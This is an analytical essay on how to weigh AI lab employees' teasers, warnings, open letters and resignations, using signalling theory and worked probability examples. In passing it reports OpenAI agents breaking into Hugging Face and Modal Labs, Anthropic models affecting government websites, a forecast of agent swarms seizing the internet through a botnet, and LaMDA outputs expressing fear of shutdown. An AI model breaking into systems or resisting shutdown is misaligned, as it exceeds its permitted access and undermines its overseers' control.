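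On January 17, Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's leading researchers on reasoning, complained of "lots of vague AI hype on social media." He saw good reasons for optimism but said that many research problems remained unsolved and that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence. Three days later, Altman wrote that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month. He told followers to cut their expectations "100x" but also promised "very cool stuff."

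The rumor was wrong, but none of the quoted employees had said that OpenAI had built AGI. McAleer's post comes closest, and it could be a joke, a boast about a research plan or a report of something he had seen. Staff who were merely delighted with o3 would have written much the same things as staff who had seen AGI, so the posts were very weak evidence for the rumor. They were better evidence that people inside OpenAI expected rapid progress, and that expectation turned out to be right. In September 2026 the company published an unreleased internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

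Brown's post deserved more weight than the teasers because it was less flattering to his employer. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, he used one of the lower and more precise messages. Altman's denial also went against the apparent interest of a company that benefits from excitement, but a chief executive with products about to launch has a reason to lower expectations. His statement that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month was the most useful thing he wrote, because anyone could check it a few weeks later.

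### Hints and rumors in 2026

By August 2026, rumors of new models usually spread in the same way. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes a typical frenzy, which starts with "leo," a leaker with more than 34,000 followers whom the article calls reliable. "Chubby," an account with more than 130,000 followers, picks up the post, and investors and writers add their own theories. That month, an OpenAI employee's post about Codex, the company's coding tool, set off guesses about the release date of a model called Astra, with some people turning to numerology.

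A listener may see a dozen excited posts that all go back to one remark. If one employee's post has the likelihood ratio of 1.2 used earlier, posts from three employees who had each seen different evidence would raise a listener's probability from 20% to 30%. A post from one employee, repeated by two other accounts, would raise it only to 23%.

Some hints are accurate. The day before OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Altman posted a cryptic cooking video hinting at the release, according to Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation*. The hint was accurate about the timing but didn't indicate how good the model was. Altman controlled the timing, and a false alarm would have annoyed the customers he wanted to attract.

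In a more striking case, OpenAI heard rumors on September 1, 2026, that mathematicians had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. There was real work behind the rumors. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made a breakthrough on August 15 after almost a year of work related to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI took the rumors seriously enough that it ran its internal model on every open Millennium problem, and the model's agents reached their Navier–Stokes proof on September 5.

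The rumor probably overstated the number of solutions, since the next Millennium proof to become public was Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he says he found in November. It was still worth acting on, because the mathematicians who passed it along could expect to see a proof before long and OpenAI could test the idea for itself within days. Someone reading a teaser on X usually can't expect evidence soon or test the claim themselves.

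### What makes free talk more informative

Shared interests are the simplest way to make cheap talk more credible. Sobel and Crawford found that talk can convey more as the two sides' preferences become more similar. An employee who tells a friend to postpone buying a rival's product has little reason to mislead her. The same employee posting to 50,000 strangers may want to impress them whatever the truth is. A speaker's interests can also differ from claim to claim. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, Altman told staff in a March 2026 memo to expect a "very strong model" within a few weeks that could "really accelerate the economy." He and his staff both needed a realistic date to plan their work, but he also had morale to think about, which is a reason to discount the remark about the economy.

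Reputation discourages false claims when listeners keep track of which claims came true. Suppose an anonymous leaker gains 2,000 followers from an exciting false rumor and loses 10,000 if people notice that it failed (both figures are invented). On average, the leaker gains followers from the false rumor whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. The chance is probably much higher than that for a claim with a date, but close to zero for a vague hint.

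A listener can also look at how a particular employee has posted in the past. If a researcher posted excitedly before nine of ten strong releases and eight of ten ordinary ones, her next excited post has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and would raise a listener's estimate that the coming release is strong from 20% to 22%. If a colleague posted excitedly before four of the strong releases and one of the ordinary ones, the ratio is 4, and the same estimate would rise from 20% to 50%. Few employees have a record long enough to calculate this properly, but it is often easy to see whether someone is excited about everything.

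Colleagues are some check on what employees post, because they know what the lab has built and will think less of someone who lies about it in public. Brown's complaint shows that they sometimes object openly. But he complained about vague hype in general, without naming anyone, and a post that makes no definite claim is hard to correct.

Specific claims are much more useful because they can be proved wrong. *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that when Alpöge announced his Riemann proof on November 20, he published a four-page explanation and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Running the code would have exposed a bluff. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also came with a written proof and a Lean version. In both cases, readers could judge the result without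 considering the announcer's financial stake or motives.

Economists study verifiable claims separately from cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of research in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because listeners can verify whatever they reveal. Lab employees often can't offer verifiable evidence, since confidentiality agreements forbid them to publish it. A hint without evidence is therefore not in itself a sign of bluffing, though it is more suspicious when it comes from an executive who could have released the results.

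Breaking confidentiality can also make a statement informative, because the speaker risks dismissal or a lawsuit. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, builds on earlier work showing that speakers may be able to convey more when they can also visibly waste money. A leaker takes a risk instead of wasting money, but that risk may be greater for an honest employee than for a liar, because revealing a real secret breaks an agreement, while inventing an impressive result reveals nothing. A costly signal needs the reverse, so the risk supports the claim only if outsiders can tell that the secret is real, perhaps because the leak includes a document or a detail that later checks out. If a lab leaves a steady stream of teasers unpunished, it has probably decided that they are harmless or helpful.

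### What securities law adds

Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, anyone who reads its employees' posts can buy its shares. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, forbids knowingly or recklessly making materially misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule also applies to private companies, but a listed company has many more investors who might sue, and its daily share price helps them show what they lost.

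The rule deters specific lies much more than vague enthusiasm, because courts generally treat vague optimism as puffery, meaning talk too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. An Anthropic employee takes a legal risk by falsely writing that the next model has doubled its score on a named test, but very little by writing that the world isn't ready for the model. A listing should therefore make specific claims by Anthropic staff somewhat more credible, but it does almost nothing for the credibility of vagueposts, and it gives employees who want to hype a model another reason to stay vague.

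Insider-trading law similarly makes a hint that is informative to investors riskier to post than an empty one. Employees may not trade on important information that the public lacks, and they can also get into trouble for passing it to someone who trades on it.

In July 2026 Anthropic was considering whether to require all employees to sell shares only under plans that fix the timing, amounts and prices in advance, as 董 reported in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股*, a Chinese article relaying The Information. Companies usually reserve such plans for executives. Such a plan would stop an employee from posting a hint and selling shares the same afternoon to profit from the excitement. Employees would still have an interest in a high share price, because their scheduled sales would bring in more money.

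Securities law can also explain silence. Companies preparing to list must be careful about promotion, because regulators may treat it as an improper offer of shares. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft filing on June 1 under Rule 135, which permits only a bare notice, and said little except that it had not set the number of shares or the price. If its staff posted less than usual that summer, outsiders had no reason to conclude that the models were disappointing. Alpöge found his proof on the Sunday before the listing, asked chief executive Dario Amodei about his "ability to announce," and published the day after trading began. Caution about the offering plausibly explains the wait.

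Not every sentence in a formal filing is a costly signal, even though filings carry more legal risk than posts. Anthropic's registration statement contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity," according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Investors can sue if a company leaves out a serious risk, but they have much less to complain about if it lists one that never materializes. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include a danger even when the executives think it's unlikely.

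### Vague alarm

Current employees also express alarm in vague posts. In February 2026 Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Axios mentioned the post alongside the departures of an Anthropic researcher and an OpenAI researcher that week. The radio station KFGO described it as alluding to widespread job loss. In writing about AI risk, though, "existential" usually refers to human extinction or something comparably bad. Readers could reasonably disagree about which danger Pham meant, and he gave no date or event that could prove him wrong about either.

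The post is decent evidence of how he felt. The word "finally" also suggests that something had changed his mind. Because he was an engineer at a leading lab, that may have been using the latest models, which makes it slightly more likely that they had improved a lot. The post is much weaker evidence that they would put most people out of work, and even weaker evidence that they threaten human survival.

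Alarm about jobs has one advantage over a hopeful teaser, because OpenAI would probably rather not hear it from its own staff if Wired's account of the company's research restrictions is right. But alarm can also attract a huge audience. The same week, a post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer comparing the moment to the eve of the pandemic drew 56 million views in 36 hours. An employee who calls a product frighteningly powerful is also praising its capabilities. Specific warnings by named current staff are easier to assess because they give outsiders a definite claim to test.

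### A short test for a post

1. Write down the claim, along with a date and a result that would show it to be false. If this is impossible, treat the post as evidence of the speaker's mood.
2. Consider whether this person would have posted the same thing about an ordinary model. Their earlier posts are the best guide.
3. Work out what they would lose if the claim were false, and who would be able to show that it was.
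4. Trace reposts and rumors back to the original, and count it once.

The invented employee's post, which said the model in training had left the whole team speechless, does badly on this test. If she had written that the model would solve three named open problems by March 1, an outsider would have had good reason to take her more seriously at once, and could have checked in March whether she was right.

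## Reading warnings that may also serve the employer

Warnings can be as good for business as hopeful posts. A lab executive who tells the public that the company's next system may be hard to control is also telling customers and investors that it is very powerful. Many critics therefore see the industry's talk of catastrophe as advertising, even when the speaker is specific and sounds worried.

### The case that alarm is marketing

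David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has made this charge for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks claims that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would remove startups and open-source models as competitors (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026).

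The charge makes economic sense because much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose a law required audits costing $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so the audits would take less than 0.1% of it, but they would take all the revenue of a startup that brought in $50 million a year.

An agreement to slow down could be profitable too. Labs spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and if they all slowed at once, each could spend less without falling behind. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks told the two labs to slow down on their own, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel."

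A reputation for caution also attracts staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He means this as proof that good practices spread, because rivals copy whatever wins recruits. But a company that wins recruits this way has a reason to talk about danger whether or not the danger is large. Customers do not seem to mind the talk either, since Anthropic's revenue in August was more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025.

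Skeptics can accept that these warnings are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. An executive with a dozen sincere worries can talk mostly about the ones whose remedies suit the company, perhaps without noticing, so evidence of sincerity doesn't answer this criticism.

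### What warnings cost the companies

Most industries, including airlines and drug companies, play down the dangers of their products. They would presumably talk about catastrophe more if doing so were reliably good marketing.

Warnings about catastrophe have made AI executives unpopular in Washington. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers and White House advisers say that even officials who favor AI wish its leaders would stop talking about global catastrophe and just build their products safely. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary." The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei for feeding the public hostility that has held up construction of the data centers every lab depends on.

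In his answer to Baker, Amodei said that warnings from AI leaders are not the main cause of the public's negative view, which he blamed on a crisis of trust. If he is right, his warnings have harmed the industry less than Baker thinks, which slightly weakens the case for treating them as costly signals.

Warnings can also help people who sue the company that issued them. If an AI system causes a harm that its developer has already described in print, the developer will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen it. Investors have shown little alarm so far, and Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion despite the existential risks in its registration statement, so a skeptic can fairly say that this cost has yet to appear.

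Amodei told his critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. A $50 million audit that applies only to the largest labs does not harm the startup in the example above. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when the state adopted it in 2025. OpenAI said only afterward that it could "live with it." If such rules benefited every large lab, OpenAI should have been more enthusiastic. This does not address Karpf's narrower complaint that Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

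Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. He may himself benefit if AI companies face few rules. He has also conceded that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that shares his dislike of the company's policies. If so, the warnings are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

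### Questions to ask of a warning

A listener should first ask who gains if people believe the warning, and should ask this separately about the danger and the proposed remedy, because a lab could gain from either claim and lose from the other. Saying "Our model can break into banks" makes the model look impressive, and adding "The government should therefore license models like ours" might keep competitors out.

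It also matters whether the speaker asks for something that would hurt the employer. A request to halt the company's main product counts for more than a request for further research. The potential harm has to be multiplied by the chance that someone grants the request, because a company risks little by demanding a law that Congress is very unlikely to pass.

The last test is whether the employer would have preferred the speaker to stay silent. If the speaker is an ordinary employee, the company's reaction is good evidence. A chief executive largely decides what the company says, so the test is instead whether shareholders and customers would rather not have heard the warning.

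OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs shows why it can be hard to tell whether a warning also serves the employer. The news made the agents look capable, but it also showed that OpenAI's controls had failed and gave the victims grounds for complaint. OpenAI would surely have preferred that the incident had never happened. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have stayed silent if it could, because the victims might have gone public first. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, a cost it could have avoided.

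### What a signature on "Pacing the Frontier" cost

A week after that disclosure, employees of several frontier AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier." They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). A copy of the list made that day by GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison noted that there were 1,324 by early August.

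Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI appear near the top of the list. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the next day. An engineer has little to fear from signing a statement that their chief executive has also signed. Anthropic's signatories equalled about a tenth of the staff it had when it listed, and employees there may have felt more awkward leaving their names off than adding them.

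Signing probably carried some risk for some people. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) stayed anonymous, compared with 46% of the 13 people behind the 2024 "right to warn" letter. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have worried about a manager or a future employer. People who signed before learning which executives had signed also took more of a risk than those who signed after the executives' endorsements.

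The signatories asked for little that would hurt their employers. They wanted governments to develop the means to slow AI development, but did not call on any lab to slow down now. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed but said he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought trying to control the pace could do more harm than good. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the signer believes a catastrophe is close.

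Stronger views exist inside the labs. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Madison Mills of Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A public letter demanding a stop to training, with 867 names on it, would have been far more costly to sign.

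A few comments on the list go beyond the shared text. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophic risks much more likely. This criticizes his employer by name and does nothing to advertise Google's products. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month and have significantly sped up his team's progress. His comment also makes Anthropic look good, so a listener should weigh it more like a hopeful post, though one from someone in an excellent position to know.

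The breadth of the list is some evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory. Rules designed to help Anthropic would not obviously help the 330 signatories at OpenAI. Nor would rules that favor large companies help staff at smaller ones like Thinking Machines, whose chief scientist, John Schulman, is the first name on the list.

Schulman's stated reason also suggests that the letter could be useful without being a costly signal. He wanted to make it common knowledge that the labs might need a way to coordinate, so that everyone would know it and know that the others knew it. If each lab would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, cheap talk can be enough for them to coordinate, because no lab gains by lying about its willingness. But if each lab would most like to keep going while the others slow down, it has an incentive to sign and then carry on. Axios' *AI labs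 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the second view. Since a lab could readily sign in either case, its signature can't show which view is correct.

### Amodei's proposals of September and November 2026

Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026). He wrote that the labs must improve their models more slowly, and he proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

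Anthropic might gain from a limit on the pace of AI development. Karpf observes that it was winning the AI race at the time, and a leader has more reason than its pursuers to like a limit that applies to everyone. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage." But he also thinks that AI is now speeding up AI development. If so, the lab with the best model could expect its lead to grow, and it would lose more from a limit than any other lab.

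Anthropic gave up fairly little in the only step it took alone. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent when they share desks with people who earn several times as much and might one day hire them. He also quotes another critic who says Anthropic could revoke the authority of METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested. The commitment would have been more informative if Anthropic had made it hard to withdraw.

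Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast has a date, but "could be capable" makes it hard to test. If no such attack happens by September 2027, he can say that the agents were capable but safeguards worked.

In his November 30 essay, he asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. All of these measures could hurt Anthropic, and the power to block releases could hurt it badly.

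He made two further requests that fit poorly with the capture theory. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks that states remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the new law not protect a company from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single federal rule and protection from lawsuits.

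The history makes the first request less impressive. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft AI safety bill that would have overridden state laws, a step the company had broadly opposed until then. Curi reported that the draft drew a backlash and that a senior Anthropic policy official backed away from parts of it. By November, favoring stricter state laws was partly a way to repair relations with safety advocates.

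Amodei's requests also have a lower expected cost to Anthropic than they would if Congress were about to act on them. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after his first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Suppose his proposals would cost Anthropic $10 billion if enacted, and there is a 5% chance that they become law because he spoke. The expected cost of speaking would then be $500 million, for a company valued at $1.5 trillion.

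Sacks had suggested a more convincing alternative in September, when he told the labs that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. A lab that stopped alone would send a costly signal, but a refusal to stop gives outsiders little evidence of whether an executive is sincere. A sincere executive could refuse because less careful rivals would take the lead, and an insincere one could refuse because stopping is expensive.

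Anthropic did take a smaller step. Amodei confirmed that it had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. At the August rate, the company took in about $7.5 billion in six weeks. If having the next model six weeks sooner would have raised that revenue by a tenth, the delay cost about $750 million, and possibly more if a rival used the time to catch up.

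This is better evidence of sincerity than either essay's requests, because Anthropic bears the cost whether or not Congress acts. But outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway for technical reasons. Now that Anthropic is listed, though, investors could sue an executive who invented a delay.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

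Anthropic had faced a similar decision about a finished product in April 2026, when it declined to offer Claude Mythos Preview for general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Instead, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, which few companies would want to do with a leading product. But it also gained prestige, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound very powerful. The organizations that received the model also got to know a product they might later pay for. By June, Amodei was using the model's name as a measure of danger, writing about "Mythos-class" cyber risks in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

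Anthropic decided to withhold the model and, separately, to announce that it had done so. It could have kept the model for internal use and told nobody, losing the sales and gaining no prestige. The withholding may therefore count as a sacrifice, but the announcement doesn't. Outsiders don't have the facts to judge how large the sacrifice was. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely in April, it gave up little. The restriction was also short, since on June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's revenue still reached a pace of $47 billion a year in May.

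Publicity about danger can harm a company in ways it does not choose. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5. If Anthropic's description of Mythos helped persuade officials that such models were a security matter, that description cost Anthropic some foreign business as well as bringing it prestige.

Listeners could check the warning without settling the question of motive. The selected organizations could try the model on their own software, and others could study the published results. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's warning was substantially right about exploiting flaws and less well supported about finding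 them, which nobody could have worked out from what the company gave up.

### Why a rival lab discounts a true warning

Warnings need to reach other labs, which would also have to slow down, but those labs have particular reason to be suspicious. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, analyzes two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab may gain ground by alarming its rival into slowing down. The rival knows this, so it suspects that the evidence exaggerates the risk, even when the evidence is sound.

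Selective disclosure makes the suspicion worse. To take an example with invented figures, suppose a test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if a danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. If a lab announces one test in advance and the result is alarming, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a rival that had put the probability of danger at 20% should raise it to 43%.

Suppose the rival suspects the lab of running five independent tests and mentioning only the alarming ones. At least one of the five will be alarming 99% of the time if the danger is real, but also 67% of the time if it isn't. The ratio falls to about 1.5, so the rival's estimate that the danger is real rises only to 27%. The rival will discount the warning just as much if the lab ran only one test but can't prove it. When labs leave out reassuring results to make a warning more forceful, they make the next warning harder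 to believe.

Leaving out embarrassing results damages trust in much the same way, because people who suspect a lab of choosing which dangers to mention will discount the ones it does mention. At a White House gathering in late September, Amodei did not disclose safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites, Curi reported. The company told officials on October 8 and then published a blog post on a Friday evening. Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete, and Amodei's September essay had acknowledged that incidents had happened at Anthropic too. Even so, one official complained that the company was "hiding the ball."

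A rival lab may believe a warning and still not act on it. Suppose a safety project costs each lab 10 and, if the danger is real, saves it from a loss of 100. If both labs act together, the project is worthwhile for each whenever the danger is more than 10% likely. A lab that acts alone also loses a market position worth 50, so it will go first only if the danger is more than 60% likely. If an alarming test raises the estimate to 43%, neither lab will go first, although both would be better off acting together.

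The ICML paper finds a trap of this general kind, in which labs set too high a threshold of risk for taking action because they fear losing their position. It calls this a hysteresis trap, after physical systems that stay in a state after the conditions that produced it have changed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly gloomy conclusion about "warning shots," limited disasters that everyone can see. In its model, a warning shot raises the players' estimates of the risk but does not slow a winner-takes-all race unless it also changes what they stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to impose liability.

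According to the ICML paper, a warning is most credible when rivals can almost verify the evidence themselves. A lab could publish the test as well as the result, so that rivals can run it on their own models, or let an evaluator who works with both the lab and a rival confirm how many tests it ran. But making labs' behavior more visible does not always help. In another model of racing firms, described in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), faster detection can tempt a firm to wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore destroy cooperation before restoring it.

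### How far a benefit weakens a warning

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the speaker benefits from giving it. Suppose a lab with nothing to gain from alarm would issue a certain warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't. The warning would be 8 times as likely if the danger were real, so a listener who had put the chance of danger at 20% would raise it to 67%. If warnings bring in recruits and customers, the lab might issue this one 90% of the time when the danger is real and 45% when it isn't. The ratio drops to 2, and the same listener would raise the estimate only to 33%.

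The warning still raises the listener's estimate of the danger in the second case. For it to be evidence against the danger, the lab would have to warn less often when the danger is real than when it is imaginary. This could happen if a company with a dangerous system stayed quiet to avoid lawsuits while its rivals boasted that their harmless ones were dangerous. Someone who argues that the labs' warnings show there is nothing to fear needs to give a reason of this kind, and the fact that labs profit from warnings isn't enough.

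Several warnings from people with the same motive are not much stronger evidence than one. On November 30 Amodei called for legislation, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control. If fear of AI benefits the whole industry, one motive could explain all three statements. A warning from someone who would lose business or standing by giving it is stronger evidence, as is a test result that a competitor has tried and failed to explain away.

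## How far a sacrifice shows that a claim is true

An insider's sacrifice is good evidence that the insider believes the warning. It is evidence that the warning is true only to the extent that the insider's beliefs tend to be accurate.

### The two steps in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A listener gives a 10% chance to the claim that a lab's next model will escape the lab's control. If the claim is true, 80% of the lab's employees believe it. If it is false, 30% believe it anyway, because they misread a test, have gloomy colleagues or tend to expect the worst.

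Among employees who believe the claim, 10% would resign, forfeit their unvested shares and warn the public. Among those who don't believe it, 0.1% would do the same, perhaps for attention or out of a grudge. The listener now learns that one particular employee has resigned with this warning. If the claim is true, the probability of that was

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 8.02%,

and if it is false, the probability was

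0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 3.07%.

The likelihood ratio is 8.02/3.07, or about 2.6. The listener's odds go from 1:9 to 2.6:9, which is a probability of about 22%.

Far more people would give a warning that requires no sacrifice, such as a post on social media. Suppose 50% of believers would write one, along with 30% of non-believers, who like the attention or want to fit in. The probability of a warning is then 46% if the claim is true and 36% if it is false. The ratio is about 1.3, which leaves the listener with a belief of about 12% that the claim is true.

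The resignation is much stronger evidence that the speaker is sincere than that the claim is true. Before hearing anything, the listener should think there is a 35% chance that any given employee believes the claim. A post that required no sacrifice raises that to 47%, and the resignation raises it to 98%. The listener can be almost certain that the employee who resigned is sincere and still think she is probably wrong.

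How strongly a warning shows sincerity depends on how many times as likely a believer is to give it as a non-believer. Call that number r. If an insider has an 80% chance of believing the claim when it is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the warning's likelihood ratio for the claim itself is (0.8r + 0.2)/(0.3r + 0.7).

| How many times likelier a believer is to warn (r) | Chance the speaker is sincere | Likelihood ratio for the claim | Chance the claim is true |
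|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1 | 10% |
| 1.7 (the free post) | 47% | 1.3 | 12% |
| 10 | 84% | 2.2 | 20% |
| 100 (the resignation) | 98% | 2.6 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 2.7 | 23% |
| No non-believer ever warns | 100% | 2.7 | 23% |

A sacrifice that affects all believers alike cannot raise the ratio above 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, however large it is. At that limit, the listener knows that the speaker believes the claim, and the only evidence left is that employees believe it more often when it is true. A sacrifice that makes believers ten times as likely to speak as non-believers raises the listener's confidence in the claim from 10% to 20%. One that makes them a thousand times as likely to speak raises it only to about 23%.

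Once a speaker is clearly sincere, a listener learns little from whether they gave up $2 million or $5 million. It is more useful to ask how often such people believe claims of this kind when they are false. If only 5% of employees would believe the claim when it was false, instead of 30%, the ceiling would rise to 16, and the same resignation would raise the listener's confidence in the claim from 10% to 60%. The staff's good judgment helps outsiders only when they can tell what the staff think. A free post from the same staff would raise the listener's confidence only to 14%, because so many of the people posting would not believe what they wrote.

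### How many people could have resigned

The ratio of 2.6 applies to an employee the listener picked out beforehand. Journalists instead cover whoever resigns, and in a large enough workforce somebody usually does.

If 1 in 1,000 employees would resign with a warning in a given year even if the danger were not real, a lab with 5,000 employees (slightly fewer than Anthropic had when it listed) has a 99% chance of at least one such resignation (1 − 0.999^5000). If the danger were real and 3 in 1,000 would resign, at least one resignation would be almost certain too. A listener who learns only that someone at the lab has quit over safety has therefore learned almost nothing about the danger, though the person who quit may be sincere.

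The number of resignations is much more informative than a single resignation. A hypothetical lab of 5,000 people might expect about five resignations in a year if the danger is imaginary and 15 if it is real. Fifteen resignations would then be more than 600 times as probable if the danger were real. Five would be about 90 times as probable if it were not, so five sincere and costly warnings would count as evidence against the danger. This is because each of the 4,995 people who stayed is only very slightly more likely to stay if there is no danger, but together they outweigh the five who left.

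A real calculation would be less reliable than this. Outsiders don't know how often employees resign when the danger is real or when it isn't, and the first rate could easily fall. If a company is two months from listing its shares and the average employee holds tens of millions of dollars in them, a real danger might produce five resignations instead of 15. Headlines rarely give even rough figures. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* notes that a number of AI employees have loudly quit over safety concerns, but a reader would also need to know how many employees the labs have and how many such departures to expect in an ordinary year.

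The calculation also treats each employee as deciding alone. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper on how to combine reports from partly reliable sources, explains that this requires each source's report to be unaffected by what the other sources report. In the invented example, if two employees picked beforehand independently resigned with the warning, the listener's estimate would rise from 10% to 43%. If the second resigned because the first had persuaded her to, the estimate should stay close to 22%. Most real cases lie between these two, because people at the same lab read the same test results, eat together and watch each other's posts.

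Outsiders learn less from an employee's silence when speaking out would require a large sacrifice. In the invented lab, learning that a particular employee has not written the post, which would require no sacrifice, lowers the estimated probability that the claim is true from 10% to 8.6%. Learning that she has not resigned lowers it only to 9.5%, since most people who believed the claim would have stayed anyway. They have mortgages and colleagues they like, and some think they can do more good from inside.

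Staying at a lab is also different from being silent. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that people had left labs with similar warnings before Jacob Coxon, but that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July agreed to a text describing "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human ability to understand or control it. A listener who treated all of these employees as silent because they kept their jobs would misjudge where many of them stand. Silence is most informative when employees could have agreed or disagreed with a colleague's warning with little risk or effort and did neither, though even they may simply dislike arguing in public.

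### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. He had been assigned to check its answers for prejudice, for instance against particular religions. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), he then talked with it about religion out of personal interest, and one day it generated a statement that it had a soul. Other outputs described loneliness and a fear of being turned off.

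Lemoine published a transcript. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him in July, after seven years at its parent company, according to ABC7.

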